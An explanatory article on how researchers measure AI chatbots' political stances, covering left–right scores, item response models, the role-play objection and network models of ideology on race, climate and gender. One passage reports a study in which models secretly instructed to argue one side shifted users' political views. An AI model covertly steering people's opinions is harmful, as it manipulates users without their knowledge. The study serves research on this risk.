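# Ideology networks and left–right scores as measures of an AI system's stances on race, climate and gender

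## What does it mean for an AI system to have a political stance?

A political stance is a position for or against something that divides the public. People express stances in votes, speeches and survey answers, and AI chatbots express them in their answers to questions about policing, climate policy or transgender rights. Researchers and companies usually sum up a chatbot's stances in a single left–right score, often on the same scale as voters or politicians. A separate tradition in the study of politics describes an ideology, a set of ideas that a group shares and believes fit together, as a network of linked values, attitudes, beliefs and reasons. Both kinds of measurement depend on what counts as a stance for an AI system.

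Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, put questions from a large US opinion survey to 43 AI models. One question was whether the government should keep a national register of police officers who have been investigated or disciplined for misconduct. Mistral Nemo, a model from the French company Mistral, answered "No".

An observer could record three things about this exchange. The first is the prompt and the model's answer, "No". The second is an attributed stance, a position that an observer ascribes to a speaker based on what it says. Here, the attributed stance is that Mistral Nemo opposes this kind of police oversight. This is already a generalisation, since it implies that the model would answer much the same way if the question were worded differently. An observer could go further still and record a belief, in this case that a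 register would treat officers unfairly. A model could print "No" without holding that belief, which, if it exists, would be something about the model that explains the answer.

The prompt also made it hard for the model to avoid taking a side, because it required a one-word reply in the role of a US voter. A default stance is one a system takes without being asked to, for instance when a user wants a neutral summary of police reform and gets an account that favours one camp. A survey answer is at best indirect evidence of a default stance.

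### Expressed positions and functional beliefs

A language model is a program that takes a text and computes the probability of each possible next token, which can be a word, part of a word or punctuation mark. The system draws one token from this distribution, adds it to the text and repeats the process (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023, *Role-Play with Large Language Models*). The probabilities come from training on a vast body of human writing, so a model that has had only this training can continue a speech from either party. Post-training then turns it into an assistant. For Llama 3.1, Meta fine-tuned the models on example answers, used a second model trained on human preferences to pick the best of many sampled answers, and then trained the models directly on pairs of answers to favour the preferred one. A model can answer a question about police registers one way most of the time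 even if nobody at the company decided how it should answer.

Aldahoul and colleagues define an AI system's politics by its behaviour. When asked many political questions many times, a model shows fairly stable patterns in the positions it expresses, and researchers can place these in the same spaces they use for human politicians and voters. Aldahoul and colleagues call these patterns "LLM ideology" (LLM stands for large language model) and make no claim about inner states. They compare this to how political scientists infer legislators' ideology from recorded votes, without observing what the legislators think.

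Aldahoul and colleagues describe limits to the comparison. People are at least partly consistent in their views because they feel some discomfort when they contradict themselves, belong to parties and communities, and can lose face by being inconsistent in public. None of these pressures acts on a language model, and any consistency it shows is a by-product of its training data and post-training. Its answers also depend much more on the setting. A legislator plausibly has one underlying position across votes, while a model has a different distribution of answers for each combination of role, instructions and wording. The team had its models answer as a voter, as a Supreme Court judge and as a member of the House of Representatives, and calls the results "role-conditioned ideological patterns". The same models can look moderate beside legislators and strongly liberal beside voters.

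This definition is modest and easy to check, but it gives no reason to expect that a pattern in survey answers will carry over to anything else the model does. A functional account of belief requires more. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) gave eight models two questionnaires from human psychology about what the world is like, and they speak freely of the models' beliefs. They mean that a model believes p to the extent that "treating it as believing p helps explain and predict its behavior". They add that readers may prefer to call these quasi-beliefs, a term from the philosopher David Chalmers.

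Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that the systems people converse with are quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. He draws on interpretivism, the view that to have a belief is to behave in ways that the belief makes sense of. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, points out that Chalmers uses the interpretivist definition only to stipulate what the new word "quasi-belief" means, so nobody has to accept it as a theory of belief.

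The two definitions require different evidence on the police question. Under the behavioural definition, Mistral Nemo's "No" is one entry in a pattern of answers. Under the functional definition, to say that the model quasi-believes that registers harm officers is to predict how it will behave on other tasks. For example, it should tend to put the risks to officers near the top of a briefing on the subject and, when grading two student essays, be a little more generous to the one against the register. If no such tendencies appear, the quasi-belief explains nothing beyond the original answer.

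A critic could fairly object that even very simple systems have quasi-beliefs. Treating a robot vacuum cleaner as believing that there is a wall ahead does predict that it will turn. The value of the notion for language models therefore depends on how much it predicts, which Smolin and Wilder (2026) measured in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They took 500 cases in each of three domains: deciding whether to test a patient for kidney disease, playing the hidden-role game Werewolf, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. For each case they collected a model's answers to 16 different prompts, some asking for a probability and others for a decision or a bet. From some of the answers they inferred the model's degree of belief, a single number between 0 and 1, and used it to predict the answers they had held back. For the most capable models, the predictions put pairs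 of cases in the right order roughly 80 to 95 per cent of the time. Weaker models did much worse.

So attributing a belief to a capable model can help predict what it will do. But all three domains concern an unknown fact, such as whether a patient has kidney disease. Whether there should be a police register is a question about what ought to be done, and we can't assume the result also holds for questions of that kind. It bears more directly on factual political questions, such as whether human activity is the main cause of climate change.

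It is also uncertain what would hold the belief. Chalmers takes the quasi-agent to be a virtual entity that belongs to the memory thread of a particular conversation, rather than the abstract model or the hardware that runs it. Smolin and Wilder found that a model's inferred beliefs shift while it reasons through a case, so two runs of the same model can reach different beliefs. On this view, "Mistral Nemo's stance on policing" summarizes many short-lived conversations, much as "the view of the electorate" summarizes the views of many voters.

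### The role-play objection

The most direct challenge to all of this is the argument that a chatbot has no stance of its own because it is only ever playing a part. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds make the best-known version of this argument, writing that with a dialogue agent "it is role-play all the way down". In their account, the text a language model receives sets up a character, usually a helpful assistant, and the model continues the text with what that character would plausibly say. If the user changes the character, the answers change too, and there is no authentic voice underneath.

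They illustrate the point with the game of twenty questions. A person playing the game picks an object and sticks to it, but a chatbot doesn't pick one and only gives answers consistent with its earlier ones. If the player asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates that reply, it will sometimes name a different object that fits just as well. A political stance could be like that object. The pretend voter answered "No" about the register, but perhaps a rerun, or a slightly different pretend voter, would have answered "Yes" without contradicting anything earlier.

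The objection rules out less than its slogan suggests. *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (Shanahan, 2024) makes a claim about usage, that it is not always appropriate to speak of belief based on what a language model says, even where the word would be fine for a person who said the same thing. *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024) adds that when an assistant answers factual questions, there is little to distinguish playing the part from the real thing. Any competent assistant character will say that Paris is the capital of France. That concession doesn't help much with the police register, though, because helpful and well-informed people disagree about it.

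Role-play also seems to come in degrees. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had language models play historical figures, such as Charles Darwin, who held beliefs that science has since rejected. They trained a probe, a simple classifier, to tell true statements from false ones by the model's internal activity. A system prompt made Llama 3.3 70B claim the assigned identity every time, yet its internal representation of truth changed little. Fine-tuning the model on 300 question-and-answer examples in character moved the probe's score for the figure's false beliefs by only 0.05, on a scale where 0 is the model's typical false statement and 1 its typical true one. A more thorough form of character training moved the score by 0.12, and the model then defended those beliefs under challenge about 62 per cent of the time, compared with 14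 per cent after the lighter fine-tuning.

This suggests that a sentence of instruction mostly changes what the model says, while training a character into the model can begin to change its internal representations. Post-training also instills a character, so the assistant's habitual answers may be more deeply embedded in the model than those it gives when asked to play a voter. This inference is tentative. Sturgeon and colleagues studied facts, and they warn that their probes may pick up how likely or coherent a statement is. It is unclear what such a probe would measure in "a police register is a good idea", which has no agreed truth value to train on.

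The usual reply to the objection is that the text reaches readers whatever the system's inner workings. Shanahan and colleagues partly concede this when they write that, once role-play has real effects, the distinction between an agent that only role-plays acting for itself and one that really does so "starts to look a little moot". Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, takes a stricter view of meaning but reaches a conclusion close to this one. He argues that a chatbot's output is literally meaningless and has meaning only within a game of make-believe, but that people can still learn from it, somewhat as they learn from an instrument reading.

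The evidence is mixed on whether readers' politics move as well. Aldahoul and colleagues had 1,523 Americans consider proposals on guns, immigration, policing and taxes, in most cases after a three-minute chat with a model. Models with a hidden instruction to argue one side shifted people's stances by about 10.6 percentage points more than the same models without it. Models that simply discussed the topic had no detectable effect, and the team could rule out even the smallest effect it had decided in advance to count as meaningful. The reply therefore holds for models that someone has steered, but for default stances it depends on effects that might build up over months of use, which a single short chat can't show.

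Still, the reply seems good enough to justify measurement, even though it shifts the question from what the model believes to what its text does rather than refuting the objection. Researchers can defensibly report an attributed stance together with the role and wording that produced it, but they need separate evidence for claims about belief.

### From answers to a score

Researchers who want to turn many attributed stances into one number start with an answer matrix, which has a row for each respondent and a column for each question. To compare language models with voters, Aldahoul and colleagues used the answers of 60,000 Americans to 46 policy questions in the 2022 Cooperative Election Study, and added 41 models as extra rows. For the comparison with Congress, the rows were 1,327 legislators and the columns were 1,221 floor votes.

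The simplest score would code every conservative answer as +1 and every liberal answer as −1 and take the average. This gives every question the same weight and relies on somebody's judgement about which answer is the conservative one. Principal component analysis gets the weights from the data. Write x₁, x₂ and so on for a respondent's coded answers, each with the average answer to that question subtracted. The score is a weighted sum,

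s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₄₆x₄₆,

and the method chooses the weights that spread the respondents' scores out as widely as possible, on the condition that the squares of the weights add up to one. A question gets a large weight if the answers to it go along with the answers to many others. It gets a small one if knowing the answer tells you little about the rest.

Researchers name the axis left–right only after they see Democrats gather at one end and Republicans at the other; the procedure itself doesn't use those labels. Because the matrix contains 60,000 people and only 41 models, the people's answers determine the axis. A model's score shows where its answers would put it on the main axis along which American voters differ. In the 2022 survey, that axis accounted for 32 per cent of the variation in answers, so it doesn't capture about two thirds of the differences between respondents.

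An item response model works from the other direction. It supposes that every respondent has a position on the line and that this position sets the odds of each answer. In the two-parameter version,

P(yes) = logistic(a(θ − b)), where logistic(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

P(yes) is the probability that the respondent answers yes to a question. The logistic function turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, and turns 0 into one half. θ (theta) is the respondent's position, with higher values further to the right. The question's location, b, is the position at which a respondent is equally likely to answer yes or no. The question's discrimination, a, determines how sharply the probability changes around that point. If yes is the left-wing answer, a is negative. If a is close to zero, the answer provides almost no information about the respondent's position. Political scientists call the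 θ that best accounts for someone's recorded votes or answers an ideal point.

Two of the survey's proposals are to spend $25 billion more on border security and to halve legal immigration over ten years. For illustration, if the border question had a = 2 and b = 0 and the immigration question had a = 1 and b = 1, a respondent at θ = 0.5 would support the border spending with probability logistic(1), or 0.73, and the immigration cut with probability logistic(−0.5), or 0.38.

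Scoring a chatbot runs this backwards. Say it answers yes on the border and no on the immigration cut. If answers are independent once θ is given, which the model assumes, the probability of this pair is the product of the two separate probabilities:

| θ | P(yes, border) | P(no, immigration cut) | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

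The product peaks at about 0.46 when θ is near 0.67, so 0.67 is the chatbot's ideal point. If the chatbot instead rejected the border spending and accepted the much more drastic cut, the best θ would be about −0.23, where the probability of the pair is only 0.14. The procedure returns a score in both cases, and readers can't tell from the score alone that the second pair of answers fits the line badly.

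The direction of the scale is also a convention in these models. Reversing the sign of every θ, a and b leaves every probability unchanged, so researchers have to choose which end is positive. For the Supreme Court, Aldahoul and colleagues fixed Antonin Scalia at the positive end and Ruth Bader Ginsburg at the negative end. For Congress, they used W-NOMINATE, a related method for roll-call votes, to place members in two dimensions.

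### What makes a measure an index

The arithmetic always produces a number, so we need further evidence that the number is meaningful. Here, "index" means a measure that stays stable when the wording changes, tracks what it is meant to track, and predicts something that a simpler measure does not.

Stability is the easiest of these to check, and the scores are fairly stable for models that keep answering. Aldahoul and colleagues repeated their voter questions under five other framings and computed Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance. When they reworded the instruction telling the model to answer as a voter, average agreement with the original answers was 0.77. It was 0.72 when they removed the voter role and 0.62 when they asked the model to answer "as an LLM". These averages cover the 33 models that took a side on at least half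 of the questions under every framing. Across the wider set, which includes models that stopped answering, average agreement under the "as an LLM" framing was 0.53.

Mistral Nemo's results show why this kind of check is necessary. When researchers repeated the survey questions with the answer options in a fixed order, the model was almost perfectly consistent, with an agreement of 0.96 on a similar scale. When they shuffled the options, its agreement dropped to 0.53, while that of OpenAI's GPT-4o stayed at 0.97. Mistral Nemo was one of four models the researchers excluded from their issue-by-issue scores for refusals, instability or sensitivity to answer order. The "No" on the police register may partly reflect where "No" appeared in the list.

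A stable score can still measure the wrong thing. Suppose one chatbot declines most political questions and another gives an even mix of liberal and conservative answers. If refusals count as neutral, both score near the centre, though the first has expressed few positions. In *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025) separate these cases by fitting two item response models, one for whether a system answers and one for which way it leans when it does. To check the scale, they fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 and a small Llama model to be liberal or conservative, so they knew roughly where those versions should fall. The original models avoided the questions more than they leaned either way. The design is worth copying, but its 630 responses to each prompt come from only six systems, all now old.

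Prediction is the hardest requirement, and extra complexity is justified only if it improves prediction. Smolin and Wilder used a model much like the two-parameter one, with degree of belief in place of θ. They tried adding a second dimension and, separately, a more flexible curve. Neither detectably improved the predictions, so they kept the single number. A network of linked ideas has many more parts than a line. To justify them, it would have to use some of a chatbot's stances on race, climate or gender to predict the rest better than θ can.

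## Why do some researchers treat ideology as a network of ideas?

Researchers in the network tradition also start by asking how well one stance predicts another. In *The nature of belief systems in mass publics* (1964), the political scientist Converse defined a belief system as a set of ideas and attitudes bound together by some form of constraint. In its static sense, constraint is how well an observer could predict a person's other opinions from one of them. For example, someone who knew that an American in the 1950s opposed expanding Social Security could guess that the same person opposed federal aid to education and steeply progressive taxes.

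Converse also defined constraint in a dynamic sense, as the probability that changing one's mind about one idea would force a compensating change in another. For example, a voter may like a party, favour a policy and be glad that the party supports it. If the party reverses its position, the voter has to change their view of either the party or the policy. The view that changes is the less central of the two.

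Logic explains little of this constraint. Nobody can consistently want more spending, lower taxes and a smaller deficit, yet Americans who favoured more welfare services at the time tended to be keener than others on cutting taxes. Converse thought most constraint was social, with a very small number of people combining ideas into packages that everyone else accepts as natural wholes. People can learn "what goes with what" in a package without learning why. Most Americans had learned that communists were atheists, but Converse doubted that more than a quarter had even tried to explain the connection.

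A left–right score uses only the first level, because it depends on which answers occur together. Several of the network methods below are meant to record the second level.

Converse also doubted that most voters had much of either. He used long interviews with a national sample in 1956 to class 2.5 per cent of Americans as ideologues, who judged parties by an abstract standard such as liberal versus conservative, and another 9 per cent as near-ideologues. The largest group, 42 per cent, judged parties by how they would treat groups such as farmers or working people. One man called himself a strong Socialist because Socialists stood up for the working man against the rich, but he felt strongly that private business should run electric power and housing.

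The same gap appeared in answers on specific issues. Among candidates for Congress in 1958, the average association between two domestic issues was 0.53, on a scale where 0 means no association. In the general public it was 0.23. The average association between issues and party preference was 0.39 for candidates and 0.11 for the public. Converse concluded that the candidates' answers would suit factor analysis, a relative of the principal component method that produces many left–right scores, but that the public's answers had almost no common pattern to extract. A single left–right scale summarises opinions well only where constraint is high.

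### Core, adjacent and peripheral concepts

High constraint doesn't show what the ideas in a package mean to the people who hold them. The political theorist Michael Freeden addressed that question in *Ideologies and Political Theory* (1996). He describes an ideology as an arrangement of political concepts such as liberty, equality and order. Each concept has several defensible meanings, and the concepts around it largely determine which one the ideology uses. An ideology can't lose its core concepts without becoming a different ideology. Adjacent concepts narrow the meaning of the core. Peripheral concepts tie the arrangement to particular times and policies, and they change most easily.

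Liberty is a core concept of liberalism, along with others such as individualism, progress, rationality and limited power. But liberty alone doesn't settle whether a liberal should support compulsory unemployment insurance. If liberty is closely tied to private property, it mostly means that the state leaves people and their possessions alone, and the insurance looks like an intrusion. Many British liberals of the early twentieth century made property less central and tied liberty more closely to welfare. They came to see liberty as a real chance to develop one's abilities, which a person with no work and no savings hardly has, so liberty became a reason to support the insurance.

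Both camps would have told a pollster that they valued liberty. A left–right score would have separated them because they disagreed about the policy, but it would not have shown their disagreement about what liberty requires. In network terms, Freeden's concepts are the nodes, and the edges are the ways one concept fixes the meaning of another. The method's weakness is that it relies on interpretation. Two careful readers can disagree about whether property belongs to the core of liberalism, and Freeden offers no calculation that would settle it.

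### Finding the centre in survey data

Belief network analysis uses a calculation to test theories about which idea holds the others together. Boutyline (2017) developed the method with the sociologist Stephen Vaisey in a chapter of *Theories and Methods for a Cognitive Macro-Sociology of Culture*. One such theory, from the linguist George Lakoff, is that people think of the nation as a family, and that conservatives apply a strict model of parenting to politics while liberals apply a nurturing one. The rival theory, which goes back to Converse, is that people first acquire a political identity and then use it to decide whose opinions to adopt.

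The method starts with the same kind of answer matrix as a left–right score. Each question becomes a node. For every pair of questions, the researcher computes the correlation r across all respondents and draws an edge of length 1/r², so a correlation of 0.5 gives a length of 4 and a correlation of 0.1 gives a length of 100. The researcher then finds the shortest path between each pair of nodes, which may run through other nodes. A node's betweenness is the share of all pairs of other nodes whose shortest path passes through it.

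To see why the central idea should have high betweenness, suppose that people derive their beliefs one from another, with some error at each step:

new belief = older belief + error.

Suppose everyone starts with a political identity. From it they derive a general view of regulation and a general view of women's rights, and from those a stance on a carbon tax and a stance on abortion, with an independent error added at each step. If the identity and every error have a variance of 1, each stance has a variance of 3, of which the two share only the part that comes from the identity. Their correlation is therefore 1/3, and the direct edge between them has length 9. Each stance has a correlation of 1/√3, or about 0.58, with the identity, which gives an edge of length 3. The route through the identity has length 6, so it is shorter than the direct edge.

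A simpler test would be to add up each belief's correlations with all the others and pick the highest total, but this can pick the wrong belief. If each general view leads to three stances instead of one, each general view totals 4.881 and the identity 4.878, even though all the other beliefs derive from the identity. Betweenness avoids this mistake because a belief scores higher when it connects distant parts of the network.

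Boutyline and Vaisey applied the method to 40 political beliefs of 1,543 respondents to the 2000 American National Election Study. Ideological identity, where people place themselves between liberal and conservative, had the highest betweenness, at 0.35. Support for limited government came next with 0.12, followed by gay rights with 0.10, while three questions about parenting had a combined 0.07. Ideological identity ranked first in all 1,000 random resamples of the respondents. It also reliably stayed at the centre when the researchers dropped 12 of the other beliefs at random. When they removed ideological identity itself, five beliefs were statistically tied for the centre.

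They then drew separate networks for 44 subgroups of the population to test whether different groups connect the same beliefs in different ways. Across 45 comparisons between groups, such as men and women, a median of 98.7 per cent of the correlations that were significant in both groups had the same sign. The largest differences were between people with high and low political knowledge, where 12.6 per cent of the signs differed, and between Black and non-Black respondents, where 10.5 per cent did. The groups differed much more in how strongly their beliefs were correlated. The matching signs are good evidence that groups rarely connect beliefs in opposite ways, although the comparison leaves out any correlation that is significant in only one group.

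*What Is Central to Political Belief System Networks?* likewise found identities more central than policy positions, using survey data from New Zealand. But Davis and Fishman (2022), in *Change We Can Believe In*, give reason to doubt that a belief system's centre is fixed. They found that among politically knowledgeable people, identities and policy beliefs both became more central over time, with identities gaining faster. Cassario and Brandt (2024) note in *Mapping Individual Level Belief Systems* that knowledgeable people's networks also grew denser than other people's during election campaigns. A network drawn from a single survey therefore describes only one point in time, and in an election year like 2000 it may show more organisation than usual. Davis and Fishman also criticise describing these networks as if they showed individuals changing their minds, when the data show patterns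 across a population.

### Answer options as nodes

A node labelled "abortion" stands for all the answers to a question, whichever side people took. It can show that opinions on abortion and welfare go together, but not where any particular answer falls in the network. Response-Item Networks, or ResIN, give each answer option its own node. *A “broken egg” of U.S. Political Beliefs* (Chen, Speer and colleagues, 2025) used the method to follow American opinion from 2000 to 2020 on five issues: public services, health insurance, guaranteed jobs, aid to Black Americans and abortion.

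The edges depend on how often the same people choose two options. Suppose that 40 of 100 respondents want abortion always to be legal and 30 strongly agree that government should guarantee jobs. If the two answers had nothing to do with each other, about 12 people would give both. If 20 people do, the correlation between the two yes-or-no variables, known as phi, is

(0.20 − 0.40 × 0.30) / √(0.40 × 0.60 × 0.30 × 0.70) ≈ 0.36,

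and the two nodes get an edge of that weight. If only 6 people give both answers, the correlation is negative and the nodes get no edge.

An algorithm then arranges the nodes on a plane. All nodes push each other away, while each edge pulls its two nodes together, and heavier edges pull harder. Once the forces balance, the researchers rotate the picture so that its longest dimension runs left to right.

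The resulting horizontal positions are close to those an item response model gives. In such a model, people near the same point on the scale tend to choose the same options, so those options share many respondents and their edges pull them together. Options chosen by people at opposite ends of the scale share few respondents and end up farther apart. *Response Item network (ResIN)*, the paper that sets out the method, checks it against both item response theory and belief network analysis on simulated and real data.

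The network keeps some information that a respondent's score discards. In one simulation by Chen and colleagues, 1,000 people answered 12 questions with "agree", "neutral" or "disagree". Belief network analysis produced a single cluster. ResIN produced three groups of answers and placed the neutral ones nearer to "agree" than to "disagree", meaning that a person who was neutral on one issue was more likely to agree than to disagree on another. ResIN can also identify bridges, which are answers that people from both camps choose even though they disagree about other issues.

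In the real data, the nodes for 2000 formed a loose blob in which Democrats and Republicans shared many answers. By 2020 the blob had stretched towards a line, with Democratic answers at one end and Republican answers at the other. The algorithm had no information about party, but an answer's horizontal position corresponded reasonably well to the average party leaning of the people who chose it. Chen and colleagues measure the stretching by dividing the picture's width by its height. The ratio is crude because a single stray node can change it, though they checked it on repeated samples of 80 per cent of the respondents.

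If the trend is right, a left–right score lost less information about Americans in 2020 than in 2000, at least on these five issues. The network results closely match those from item response theory, but the two approaches explain the pattern of answers differently. An item response model attributes it to each person's position on a hidden scale, and a network attributes it to links between the ideas themselves. *The structure of mass political belief systems* describes the usual version of the first view, in which right-wing beliefs come from an underlying trait such as cognitive rigidity, and argues that this version is too simple. But if both models reproduce much the same pattern from the same answers, we can't tell from the pattern alone which explanation is correct.

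### Networks from interviews and texts

Survey correlations also don't show why ideas go together, which is Converse's second level of information. Some researchers therefore ask people about the connections or look for them in what people say in public.

In *A Complex Systems Approach to the Study of Ideology* (2013), Thomas Homer-Dixon and colleagues proposed studying ideology with cognitive-affective maps, in which each node is a concept together with the feeling a person attaches to it. Ovals mark concepts the person feels good about, hexagons mark those they feel bad about, and rectangles mark neutral ones. A solid line joins two concepts that support each other, and a broken line joins two that conflict. A map of someone who opposes a carbon tax might show "carbon tax" in a hexagon, with a solid line to "government control" and a broken line to "personal freedom". The theory behind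 the maps is that people settle into combinations of ideas and feelings that fit together as well as possible, so this person's feeling about the tax should be hard to change while their views of government control and personal freedom stay the same. The maps show feelings, which the survey networks hardly capture, but an analyst often draws the map from an interview or a text, and another analyst might draw it differently.

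In *Mapping Ideologies as Networks of Ideas*, Levine (2022) asked 93 American progressives which social outcomes they valued and how those outcomes were related. Respondents said whether one outcome was a reason for wanting another, whether it would cause the other, and whether they would be more likely to support the other if it came about. The valued outcomes are the nodes, and each relationship that a respondent affirmed is an edge. These people would look nearly identical on a left–right scale. By Converse's standard they might look incoherent, because very few of their opinions correlated across the sample. But their networks were varied and mostly reasonable, and features of the networks predicted what the respondents thought of five prominent politicians.

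This suggests that each person's thinking can have a good deal of structure even when constraint across the sample is low. Levine's sample was small and not representative, and he presents the work as a pilot. People may also invent a connection when a researcher asks for one. The link between their answers and their views of politicians is some evidence against this, since purely improvised answers would be unlikely to predict anything.

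Leifeld's *Discourse Network Analysis* describes how to build several kinds of network from public debate. A coder reads newspaper articles or parliamentary testimony and records who made each statement, which concept it concerns, whether the speaker was for or against that concept, and the date. The concept can be a policy, such as emissions trading, or a justification, such as jobs. In the actor congruence network, the nodes are people or organisations, and the weight of an edge is the number of concepts on which the two take the same side. A conflict network counts the concepts on which they take opposite sides.

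Suppose a ministry supports emissions trading and nuclear power and opposes coal subsidies, while a campaign group supports emissions trading and opposes the other two. They have a congruence of 2 and a conflict of 1. A method that recorded only topics would link them with a weight of 3 and miss their disagreement over nuclear power.

Leifeld's concept network matters more for the study of ideology. It splits each concept into two nodes, such as "nuclear power: yes" and "nuclear power: no", much as ResIN splits a question into its answers. The weight of an edge between two nodes is the number of speakers who used both, and Leifeld interprets dense clusters of concepts as frames or ideologies. An edge shows only that the same speakers made both claims, not that anyone connected them in an argument. This limitation, which survey networks share, applies even when the concepts are themselves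 justifications. Joseph, Williams and Lazer's 2026 model also works with political discourse, but it sorts the ideas into values, attitudes, beliefs and rationalizations.

### Correlations across people and connections within one

Converse's dynamic constraint concerns the beliefs of a single person, whereas belief network analysis and ResIN compare people with one another. Brandt and Morgan (2022) argue in *Between-Person Methods Provide Limited Insight About Within-Person Belief Systems* that such comparisons are the wrong evidence for claims about how one person's attitudes fit together.

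Two opinions can be correlated across a population even if nobody connects them. Suppose a country has two newspapers. One persuades its readers to support both a carbon tax and affirmative action, and the other persuades its readers to oppose both. Neither paper connects the two issues, and neither do its readers. The two opinions would be perfectly correlated across the country, so belief network analysis would draw the shortest possible edge between them. Yet a reader who changed her mind about the carbon tax would have no reason to reconsider affirmative action.

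A network can also miss a connection that people do make. Suppose half the population consists of hunters who think gun rights and conservation belong together, and the other half thinks they conflict. The two patterns could cancel out, leaving a correlation of zero and no edge between two issues that everybody connects.

Converse was aware of the first problem and compared some socially produced constraint to a spurious correlation, where two things go together only because both depend on a third. Coppock and Green (2022) found evidence of this problem in survey experiments with ordinary citizens and political elites. Even when people's views were constrained in the static sense, changing one attitude did not necessarily change the related ones. They suggest that elites may hold matching opinions partly because others are more likely to criticize them for inconsistency. That would produce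 strong correlations between issues without any psychological link between them.

Boutyline and Vaisey have a good answer to the case of the hunters. Besides comparing subgroups, they calculated mutual information, which detects a relationship between two beliefs even when it runs in opposite directions in two halves of a population. If hidden groups were cancelling each other out, mutual information should have been high for some pairs of beliefs with low correlations. Instead, the two measures had a correlation of 0.91 across pairs of beliefs. This check doesn't address the case of the two newspapers, where the correlation is real and only its interpretation is wrong.

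A more direct response is to measure each person's network separately. In Brandt's conceptual similarity task, participants imagine holding one position, such as support for higher taxes, and rate how likely they would then be to hold another, such as support for abortion rights. They do this for every pair of about 10 attitudes, which takes 70 to 100 ratings. Cassario and Brandt used the task in four studies, each with between 387 and 1,156 Americans. Identities were more central than policies within individuals' networks as well, and people with more political knowledge had denser networks. Attitudes that were more central in a person's network were also more stable over time. Simulations had predicted that people with denser networks would have more stable attitudes overall, but the results on this were mixed.

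The main finding from population networks therefore seems to hold with this method too, at least in the United States. It is less clear that the task measures a person's own thinking. In Grossmann's podcast interview *How we connect our political beliefs* (2022), Brandt accepted that participants probably report a mixture of their own connections and what they have seen in the world. Brandt didn't consider this a serious problem, because people learn many of their connections by watching which opinions go together, and political knowledge explains only part of the ratings. But someone can know which opinions go together in American politics without their own view on one issue influencing their view on another, so the ratings alone can't rule out that participants are only reporting patterns they have seen.

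Experiments come closer to testing for that pull. *Belief system networks can be used to predict where to expect dynamic constraint* (2022) reports attempts to shift one attitude and measures how much the others changed. Attitudes nearer to the target in the network typically changed more. This may be compatible with Coppock and Green's findings if changes usually reach only an attitude's close neighbours. Other experimental evidence is less favourable to the theory. Cassario and Brandt report earlier work in which central attitudes were no harder to shift by persuasion than peripheral ones, although that work left out political identities.

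Researchers can also defend the network approach by giving up the claim about individual minds. An ideology is something a group shares, and correlations across a group are reasonable evidence of which ideas its members hold together. Freeden and Leifeld did not set out to map one person's thinking. This defence seems right, but it leaves a network that can't by itself predict what else will change when one person changes a stance. The network also needs a population to compare, which a single AI system does not obviously provide.

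## How does the multi-level network model work?

In most of the networks described so far, a node can be an ideal, a view on a policy or a claim of fact, and any node can link to any other. *A conceptual framework for ideology in online discourse* (Joseph, Williams and Lazer, 2026) sorts ideas into four types and restricts which types can link directly. The paper is mainly theoretical, but the current version, from November 2026, also applies the model to tweets about race.

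The paper opens with two tweets that resemble many from the weeks after George Floyd's murder in 2020. One writer was sick of tweets "putting all us white people into one box" and objected to fighting racism with more racism. The other asked readers whether they were part of the solution or the problem, and expressed belief in Black Lives Matter and in people's power to make change together.

Placing the complaint on the right and the appeal on the left is probably correct, but it leaves out what each author thinks about race. The complaint fits the ideology of colour-blindness, the view that the United States has largely moved past race and that drawing attention to race does more harm than good. The appeal fits intersectionality, the view that identities such as race, gender and class combine, that structural conditions are the main cause of inequality, and that efforts at change should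 start with the most marginalised people.

The label can also group people who disagree about the basics. A colour-blind conservative and a white supremacist may both oppose affirmative action, but only the white supremacist thinks a person's worth depends on their race. In *The Making of a Mantra*, Smith (2023) likewise found many distinct racial ideologies in how Americans talk about Black Lives Matter, All Lives Matter and Blue Lives Matter.

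Neither tweet is strong evidence by itself. The appeal doesn't mention gender or class, so a reader who calls it intersectional relies on knowledge of who usually writes such appeals. The model has to supply that knowledge in a form others can check.

### Four levels of ideas

Joseph and colleagues, like most scholars, think a group uses its ideology to explain how things are and what to do about them. They sort the concepts in an ideology into four levels. The examples here come from their list of ideas about race.

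| Level | What it is | Colour-blind example | Intersectional example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value | An abstract ideal that guides conduct | Equality, meaning the same rules for everyone | Justice as the redress of structural inequality |
| Attitude | A favourable or unfavourable evaluation | Opposition to affirmative action | Support for structural reform of housing |
| Belief | A judgement that a statement is true | Race-conscious policies are a form of racial discrimination | Racism is part of the structure of American institutions |
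| Rationalization | A reason offered to justify a belief | Universities admit Black applicants with lower test scores than white and Asian applicants they reject | The racial wealth gap today matches the redlining maps of the 1930s |

The levels run from a few abstract values to many concrete rationalizations. The order reflects which ideas inform which others. Someone who values equal rules may therefore oppose affirmative action. That attitude goes together with a belief that such policies discriminate, which the person defends with a claim about test scores. Joseph and colleagues describe the relation between attitudes and beliefs as closer to mutual support than to a hierarchy. They don't mean the order to imply that higher levels are less stable, or that a person needs a value before forming an attitude.

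The same levels apply to climate. Market freedom is a value, opposition to new climate taxes is an attitude, and the claim that human activity is the main cause of climate change is a belief. Gender is also named as a domain, but the test's list of ideas covers it only where intersectionality connects it with race.

Two concepts can link if they are on the same level or on neighbouring ones. A value can link to an attitude but not to a belief or a rationalization. With the 112 concepts in the test, this leaves about 4,300 of the 6,216 possible pairs.

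Some experimental evidence supports treating beliefs and attitudes as separate but linked. Joseph and colleagues cite Velez, Liu and Clifford, who found that arguing against the beliefs people use to justify an attitude changed the attitude more, and for longer, than arguing against other beliefs equally relevant to the issue.

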